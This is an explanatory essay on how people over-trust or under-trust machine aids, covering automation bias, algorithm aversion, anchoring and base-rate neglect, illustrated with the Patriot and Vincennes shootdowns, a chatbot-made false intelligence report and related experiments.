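### Why better machines can be harder to supervise

A machine that rarely fails gives people little reason to check it and little practice in dealing with failures. Researchers use three related terms to describe the effects. Complacency is a decline in checking after a system has worked well for a long time. Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for a rare event. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) describes the engineer Mica Endsley's standard division of situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the important information, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

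These problems reinforce one another. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels checks fewer of them and handles less of the raw information. The operator then understands the situation less well and is less able to notice when a label does not fit. When something goes wrong, the operator must rebuild that understanding before deciding what to do. The US Army general who asked for a study of Patriot crews after the accidents of 2003 described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, quotes this remark in *Patriot Wars* and concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay highly vigilant.

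A more reliable machine can even lead to more uncorrected errors in total. The number depends on both the machine and its supervisor:

uncorrected errors = machine errors × share of them that the person misses

Making an aid more reliable can increase the number of uncorrected errors if operators come to trust it too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid mislabels 100 of 1,000 aircraft and a wary operator misses 20% of its mistakes, leaving 20 uncorrected. An improved aid mislabels only 50, but the operator now trusts it and misses 60% of its mistakes, leaving 30 uncorrected. If the aid improves further and mislabels only 10, at most 10 errors can go uncorrected, even if the operator never checks it. The greatest danger can therefore come from an aid that people trust but that still needs close watching, which Hawley calls the "dangerous middle ground" of automation.

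The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which may be the hardest. They also ask the operator to monitor the machine, although people cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. The operator also loses the skills needed to take over, because the machine does the routine work that would have maintained them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

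Bainbridge also asked how a person could check a computer's decisions if the organisation had introduced the computer because human judgement was not good enough. An operator who disagrees with such a machine cannot easily tell which of them is wrong. In the calculation above, the identification signal solved this problem by giving the operator separate evidence about each aircraft. Without such evidence, telling the operator to supervise more carefully would achieve little.

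Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. By contrast, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

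### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot accidents are a standard example of automation bias, though the evidence fits the term less well than many accounts suggest. In the first, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw on their display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It appeared to be heading straight at them. The object was a British Tornado returning to its base, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

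The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's findings that the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and that the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because the power supply to its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's own investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

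Jovchevski and colleagues write that investigations found operators had followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit during the invasion, supports part of this account. He described operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles. Crews with such experiences had good reason to doubt the system in general, but to show automation bias in the Tornado case, we would need to know that this crew had accessible evidence against this classification.

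The Tornado's speed might have shown the crew that it was not a missile. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, pointed out that the aircraft was flying below the speed of sound, while the only missile in the region of the type it was mistaken for flew at about twice the speed of sound. But Postol also inferred from the British findings that the battery's data recorder had not been running, which would leave no reliable record of what the operators saw. The crew showed weak automation bias if the display showed the speed and nobody looked at it, and strong automation bias if they noticed the speed and fired anyway. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests a third possibility, that the soldiers were in no position to question the sensors, in which case they were not biased in this sense.

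The second accident, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By Hawley's account, commanders had reacted to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

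In this sequence, the officer either did not know that the launchers were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This does not fit the description of operators who overruled what they saw. In Endsley's terms, the officer failed to predict what the system would do next. An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. If the board was right, the failure to abort resembles an error of omission. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and accuses the board of hindsight bias.

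The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these accidents. It did find that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. Crews' trust in the system helped them stop missiles, but it also put friendly aircraft at risk. American Patriot units hit their own side in two of their 11 engagements.

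In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) attributes automation bias to the Patriot crews but traces it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. He reports that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft and missiles, but that this information did not reach operator training. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of firing decisions. According to Hawley's 2017 account, similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

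### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had prepared it with an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

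*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

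The analyst accepted the wrong answer, which led to an error of commission, but the published accounts do not establish that this was automation bias. Officials found the mistake by returning to the intelligence, but nobody has said publicly whether the analyst had the same material, checked any of it or had time to do so. Skipping a check would suggest weak automation bias, while seeing a contradiction and dismissing it would suggest strong automation bias.

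Research on chatbots makes either possibility plausible, though it cannot show what one analyst did. In a January study described by Defense One (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users even relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

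The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work, so readers who would have doubted a chatbot had no obvious reason to doubt the report. Readers who do not know that a machine produced a claim can spread its error without showing automation bias themselves. Warning them not to trust machines too much would not help unless the report also showed how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

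Much else about the case remains unknown. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. The Pentagon and the commands involved had not commented when CNN's story appeared. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what might have followed. CNN also reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no common standard for verifying the systems' output.

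## Algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

A person can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is better than the person's alternative. In the air-defence screen example, the operator alone mislabels 20 of 100 aircraft and the aid mislabels 10. An operator who ignores the aid after seeing it make one mistake will make twice as many errors as one who accepts every label.

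### Why people reject better advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and argued that it arises because people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who leaves the usual route and arrives 20 minutes late will probably dismiss the mistake, but might stop using a navigation app that had suggested the same detour.

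They tested this idea in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, using test scores, work experience and other application details. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both had been for 15 students. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentile points of a student's actual class standing.

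The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than the human. This happened whether the alternative was the participant's own judgement or another person's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result in 2019, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when the researchers said it came from an algorithm than when they said the same advice came from other people.

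The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues also expected people to accept a model they had not yet seen in action. The decisions also differed, because Dietvorst's participants had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, whereas Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals' estimates less accurate.

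The same person can therefore show automation bias and algorithm aversion at different times. A new operator may expect too much of an aid and follow it without checking, then, after seeing it fail, ignore it even when it is right.

### The USS Vincennes

The USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is the standard military example of people overruling a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.

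The US Navy's investigation found that recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian fighters. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and the captain had only minutes to decide. These circumstances make the case less clear-cut than a crew rejecting a correct label.

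The Vincennes incident is only partly an example of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's participants knew they were choosing between a model and a person. On the Vincennes, some of the crew seem to have misread or misreported what the system showed, and the captain acted on their reports. The crew could have made this mistake without distrusting the system.

The Vincennes case is still evidence that automation bias is not the only danger. After the Patriot accidents, it made sense to teach crews to question their screens, but the Vincennes crew needed to believe the data on theirs. Military policy has concentrated on automation bias. For example, under an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this emphasis exists partly because people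 blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. But the Vincennes case shows that rejecting a machine's output can also lead to a harmful action.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the earlier calculation, the operator who overrides the aid only when the identification signal supports the operator's own label comes fairly close. The 26 disagreements between this operator and the aid end as follows:

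| | Operator follows the aid | Operator rejects the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | 16 (correct use) | 2 (under-reliance) |
| **Aid is wrong** | 2 (over-reliance) | 6 (correct rejection) |

One way to summarise such a table is with two rates, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe in a review of 22 experiments. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, and measures how often the person changed to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, and measures how often the person kept the right answer. For this operator:

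relative AI reliance = 16 / 18 = 89%

relative self-reliance = 6 / 8 = 75%

Both rates are necessary because an operator who always follows the aid scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

The table omits the 74 aircraft on which the operator and the aid agreed from the start. In those cases, the final label does not show whether the aid influenced the operator. Researchers therefore need to record a person's answer before showing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

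A single entry in the table also does not prove a bias. A person who follows wrong advice may have had no access to evidence against it, and rejecting correct advice about one aircraft may be reasonable if, for example, the identification signal is misleading.

Many experiments measure something simpler, such as trust, agreement or switching. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. People may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust one highly because its answers match their opinions. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the machine's. An operator who ignored the aid would still agree with it about 74 of the 100 aircraft. Switching is how often people change their answer after seeing advice, whether the change helps or harms. Even the accuracy of the final decisions can mislead, because an operator who accepts every label will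 be right 90% of the time without distinguishing correct labels from wrong ones.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft experiment, participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. There were only two possible labels and the advice was right in about half of the rounds, so it must have contradicted the first answer about half the time. Participants therefore switched in somewhat less than half of the disagreements.

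The adviser's description affected how often participants switched. Researchers told them either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that testing and training were still under way. Participants switched most often for a fully trained human analyst, but when training was incomplete, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. The amount of testing the algorithm had undergone made little difference to people with little trust in AI, while those with more trust switched noticeably more often when it was well tested.

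Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the rate at which people switched to AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as slight aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

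Switching rates alone cannot support this interpretation. Suppose a participant's first answer is right in 50 of 100 rounds, and they switch to the advice in 25 rounds. They will finish with 75 correct answers if they switch only when the advice is right, but with 25 if they switch only when it is wrong. The most knowledgeable people on the curve also switch less often than the supposedly averse novices.

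A supplementary analysis offers better support because it separates helpful switches from harmful ones. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But the top of the scale includes few real experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants fully answered both questions in the AI quiz.

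Kahn and colleagues considered whether the advice was right when they compared the West Point cadets with the young, university-educated public group. The cadets switched less often, in 14% of rounds with advice compared with 23% for the public group. They switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and about equally often for an AI and a human. In the public group, neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was an AI or a human made a significant difference. The cadets' pattern is encouraging because a record of testing is a better reason to accept advice than whether it comes from a machine.

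To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public group did so in 9.0%.

These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people. Each participant had five easier rounds, each with a four-in-nine chance of including AI advice. That would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public group, close to the reported totals of 516 and 1,592. The totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even though in about half of those rounds the advice was right and could not have misled anyone.

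A second analysis covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age and practice scores. The predicted rates are 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public group (15.0% to 21.3%). These are about twice the first pair of rates, as expected after removing half of the rounds.

Even this analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice. They had no correct answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public group, we can estimate how often people abandoned a correct answer:

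| Rounds included | Cadets | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The cadets do better on every version, but the size of the problem depends on which rounds one counts. "About one round in 25" and "about one correct answer in ten" would give a commander quite different impressions of the same cadets.

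The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the counted rounds and the public group did so in 45.1%. They conclude that the groups were similarly averse to algorithms and that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

For the cadets, 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds. Only about 258 of the 516 should have contained correct advice. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answer would have been wrong in nearly 90% of those 258 rounds, although it was right in 77% of the practice rounds. Most of the 229 must therefore be rounds in which the cadet first answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. At the accuracy of the practice rounds, there would be about 200 such rounds.

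When the advice was right, the measure apparently counts every unchanged answer as a rejection. On this measure, someone who identified every aircraft correctly from the start and never switched would be scored as averse in about 50% of rounds. Both groups score a little below 50% because most people kept most of their answers. The published totals do not show how often either group actually rejected correct advice, since this depends on how many first answers were wrong. They therefore cannot show that the groups were equally averse, or that aversion was the more common error.

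This gap matters for the claim that cadets use AI better. People who are reluctant to change their minds will follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. To show that the cadets were better at telling right advice from wrong, we would need both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The public group took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They accept that the later date partly explains the cadets' greater background in AI. But in their statistical comparison of the two groups, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. This makes the three-year gap less worrying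 but also weakens the suggestion that education about AI caused the difference.

The cadets and the public group also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American military academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director invited, and may have taken the task more seriously. Many in the public group had barely learned to tell the aircraft apart, so they could not check the advice and had little to lose by accepting it.

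### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examined a decision with graver consequences, military targeting. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they proposed to give participants intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts and test which source participants deferred to more.

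Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, states only that such detail reduced aversion.

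The researchers call this result algorithm aversion, but it does not fully match the definition used here. Every round of the aircraft experiment had a correct answer. Whether an officer should approve a hypothetical strike depends on a judgement about military value and civilian harm, and the published summaries do not describe a correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the AI's recommendations were better than the alternative. Extra caution about a machine's recommendation may be a bias, or it may be sensible when many civilians could die. Likewise, the greater acceptance that came with more detail is an improvement only if the detail led people to approve more justified strikes but no more unjustified ones.

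Shereshevsky also writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. This matters because legal scholars often assume that officers will defer to a machine's targeting advice. But a comparison between AI and human sources can only show whether officers rely on one more than the other, not whether they approve strikes too readily on advice from both. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

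The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated information made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers caution that the same systems may affect decisions on a real battlefield.

### Experiments and reports from the field

None of these experiments found soldiers who routinely approved whatever a machine suggested, but some reports from the war in Gaza describe something close to that. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, cites reports that many operators of the Lavender system approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

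Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

The experiments and the reports could also both be right, because the conditions differ. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the gradual decline in checking that follows months of reliable performance. The advice participants received was right only half the time, and people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Participants did face time pressure, but only for ten aircraft.

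Targeting staff may face the same pressure for weeks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets far less attention, even from people who distrust the machine.

Orders can have a similar effect. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that a military leaves less room for deliberation when it measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures may tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting errors would look like automation bias in a table of outcomes, but a decision by senior officers would have caused them. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that civilian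 overseers may rely on an algorithm too much or too little because they lack competence, but may also have incentives to do their job badly.

Real targeting decisions also carry higher stakes, which could make people either more or less cautious. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, which would make real targeting decisions more cautious than everyday ones. But rejecting a strike in an experiment has no consequences for the participant, whereas an officer in a war may fear that a rejected target will kill fellow soldiers the next day. Anger may matter too. According to another reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* on Schneier's site, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and such feelings are likely to be stronger during a war.

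Participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers. A soldier who suspects that a study is about AI and civilian deaths has a reason to look careful, while an officer on a night shift may expect to be questioned only about delays. A military could test for this by adding cases with known answers to ordinary shifts and recording each operator's judgement before and after the advice appears. This would fill all four cells of the table for people working under real pressure, which none of these studies does.

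## Anchoring, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect with machine advice

Anchoring, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect affect people's judgment even without a machine. An operator who trusts an aid exactly as much as its record warrants can still misjudge an aircraft because the aid's label came first, matched a hunch or concerned a very rare event.

### Anchoring and the order of evidence

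Anchoring keeps an estimate close to its starting point, so the order of answers matters. People start from a machine aid's answer if they see it first, and from their own if they have to answer before seeing it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, observed both patterns among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw an AI system's findings together with the X-ray. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise it.

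Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with them more often than those who made their own diagnosis first, whether the findings were right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they adopted so many of its mistakes that their diagnoses improved only marginally. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their answer when the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion on the disputed findings. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings. The study had 19 participants from one company, so it is stronger evidence that order matters than of the size of the effect.

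A larger experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) recruited 312 people and measured how far their estimates moved from an anchor towards the true value. On average, they covered 51% of the distance when the anchor came before the relevant information and 68% when it came afterwards. With an anchor of 20 and a true value of 100, the estimates would be about 61 and 74. A late anchor therefore still influences people, but less than an early one.

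When advice is a number, researchers often calculate how much weight a person gives it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51. A weight of 0.5 means that a pathologist who first estimates 40% and then sees an AI estimate of 60% settles on 50%. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result from another experiment, in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10.

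If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average is a better guess than either, so a weight of about half does not prove that the pathologists were biased. The effect of order is stronger evidence of bias, because showing the same advice earlier does not make it more accurate.

Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, also describes simulator research in which experienced Patriot crews interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order. Early information had more influence if the crew could explain away the latest item; otherwise, the latest item had more influence. For example, a crew that first sees an aircraft on a civil route might attribute a later turn to bad weather, but could hardly explain away a missile launch.

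People also form an early impression of the machine itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Training that begins with easy cases could therefore lead operators to overrate an aid.

In an experiment, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. This fits the resource-rational account of anchoring. That account also implies that bonuses for accuracy should have helped, but they made no consistent difference.

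### Confirmation bias and selective adherence

Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues draw on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who regarded the bias as largely unintentional. It is stronger when people have committed themselves to a belief, the evidence is ambiguous, the source seems credible or they want a particular conclusion. A crew that expects an attack, sees an unclear radar track and trusts its aid would meet several of these conditions.

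Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked 81 people to read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. Participants then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and answered again. Over 648 trials, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time after a contradiction and 1.2% of the time after agreement. Their confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after a contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no significant difference.

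An unbiased person would also change their answer mainly after a contradiction, so the first two figures do not show a bias. The confidence ratings are stronger evidence, because a contradiction should lower confidence in the original answer. But the average confidence after a contradiction includes people who had switched and were rating their confidence in the AI's diagnosis.

Greater confidence after agreement is often justified, but how much depends on whether the operator and the aid make independent errors. In the earlier air-defence example, which assumed that they do, the two agree on 74 of 100 aircraft and are right about 72 of those, so agreement raises the chance that the operator is right from 80% to 97%. If the same features misled both, so that the operator also misjudged all ten aircraft that the aid gets wrong, they would agree on 90 aircraft and be right about 80 of them,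 or 89%. An operator who treated the aid as an independent check would then be too confident.

Rosbach and colleagues found a harmful version of this among pathologists, which they call false confirmation. When an AI system made the same mistake as a pathologist, it reinforced the pathologist's wrong estimate. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. The two reliance rates described earlier don't count these errors because they exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree.

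Confirmation bias can also affect who suffers from a machine's mistakes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term selective adherence for following advice when it matches one's stereotypes or beliefs and discounting it otherwise. In one of their experiments, participants assessing teachers were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

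Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, studied how people respond to discriminatory advice from a machine. They asked 260 German speakers to review suitability scores that an algorithm had supposedly calculated for applicants to two jobs. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names and photographs received scores 10% lower than equally qualified German applicants and never reached the final selection.

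Only 54 of the 130 participants who saw the biased scores reported a bias in favour of Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who saw fair scores also reported one, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report a bias, as selective adherence would predict. However, these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation, and the analysis seems to include the participants who saw fair scores and so had no bias to notice.

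On average, participants changed the scores in ways that reduced the discrimination. The published averages imply that they narrowed the gap between Turkish and German applicants by about five points for the manager's job and three for the software developer's, compared with the changes people made to fair scores. Much of the gap remained. Participants may have anchored on the scores they were shown and adjusted them too little.

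### Base-rate neglect and rare events

A base rate is how common something is in a group. Base-rate neglect means giving this information too little weight when judging a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely something is by what it resembles. For example, people consider how closely an aircraft resembles a bomber but forget to consider how many bombers are in the area.

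Suppose that 2% of the aircraft approaching an air-defence unit are hostile, and that an aid flags 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones. For 1,000 aircraft, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **Friendly** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

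(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28%

An operator who neglects the base rate may take a flag to mean that the aircraft is 95% likely to be hostile. That would be correct if half of all approaching aircraft were hostile. Here, the system flags almost all hostile aircraft and only a small share of friendly ones, but friendly aircraft are so much more common that they make up most of those flagged.

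Some doctors also neglect base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in a group in which 1% of women have cancer. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Some doctors wrongly put the figure at 80%.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake. They may start to ignore flags after more than two false alarms for every real one, although a flag raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 2% to 28%. The sensible response is usually to look for more evidence. If 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones fail to answer an identification signal, whether or not the aid flags them, about 17 of the 19 flagged hostile aircraft and 5 of the 49 flagged friendly ones would not answer. About 78% of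 the flagged aircraft that do not answer would be hostile, and 22% would be friendly.

Telling operators the aid's accuracy would not solve the problem. This aid labels 95% of all aircraft correctly, but an operator who called every aircraft friendly would be right 98% of the time and miss every attack. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, concludes that knowing overall accuracy may not be enough for people to use a recommendation as Bayes' rule requires. They may also need to know how informative the advice is in each case and how much it depends on information they already have.

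Recommendations can also change how much evidence people demand. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a design that recommended an answer with one that helped people examine hypotheses. Overall performance was the same, but people who received recommendations required less evidence for a judgement and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. When hostile aircraft are rare, such a shift could add many more false identifications than correct detections. If 20 of every 1,000 aircraft are hostile, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of friendly aircraft called hostile adds about ten false identifications, while the same rise in the share of hostile aircraft detected adds only 0.2 detections.

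Von Felten and colleagues examined what happens when the machine's advice also reflects a wrong base rate. Forty-six UK residents learned that dengue fever is very rare in Europe, then read lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue. They then saw an AI diagnosis and could change their answer. The advice came from a system trained on equal numbers of each disease for 60 cases, and from a system trained on about 90% dengue cases for another 60. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right half the time.

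Advice from the balanced system lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the unbalanced system raised them by about 58%. As the experiment went on, people using the unbalanced system also chose dengue more often before they saw its advice. But when they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for people using the balanced system.

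The researchers conclude that the human and machine biases reinforced each other, although they found little initial neglect of dengue's rarity. Their test for neglect was lenient, since participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold before any advice, despite learning that Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases. However, the balanced set contained the three diseases in roughly equal numbers, so it is unclear how many of these choices were mistakes. The experiment is stronger evidence that a machine can shift people's diagnoses than that it worsened their base-rate neglect.

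### Biases that cancel, add or feed each other

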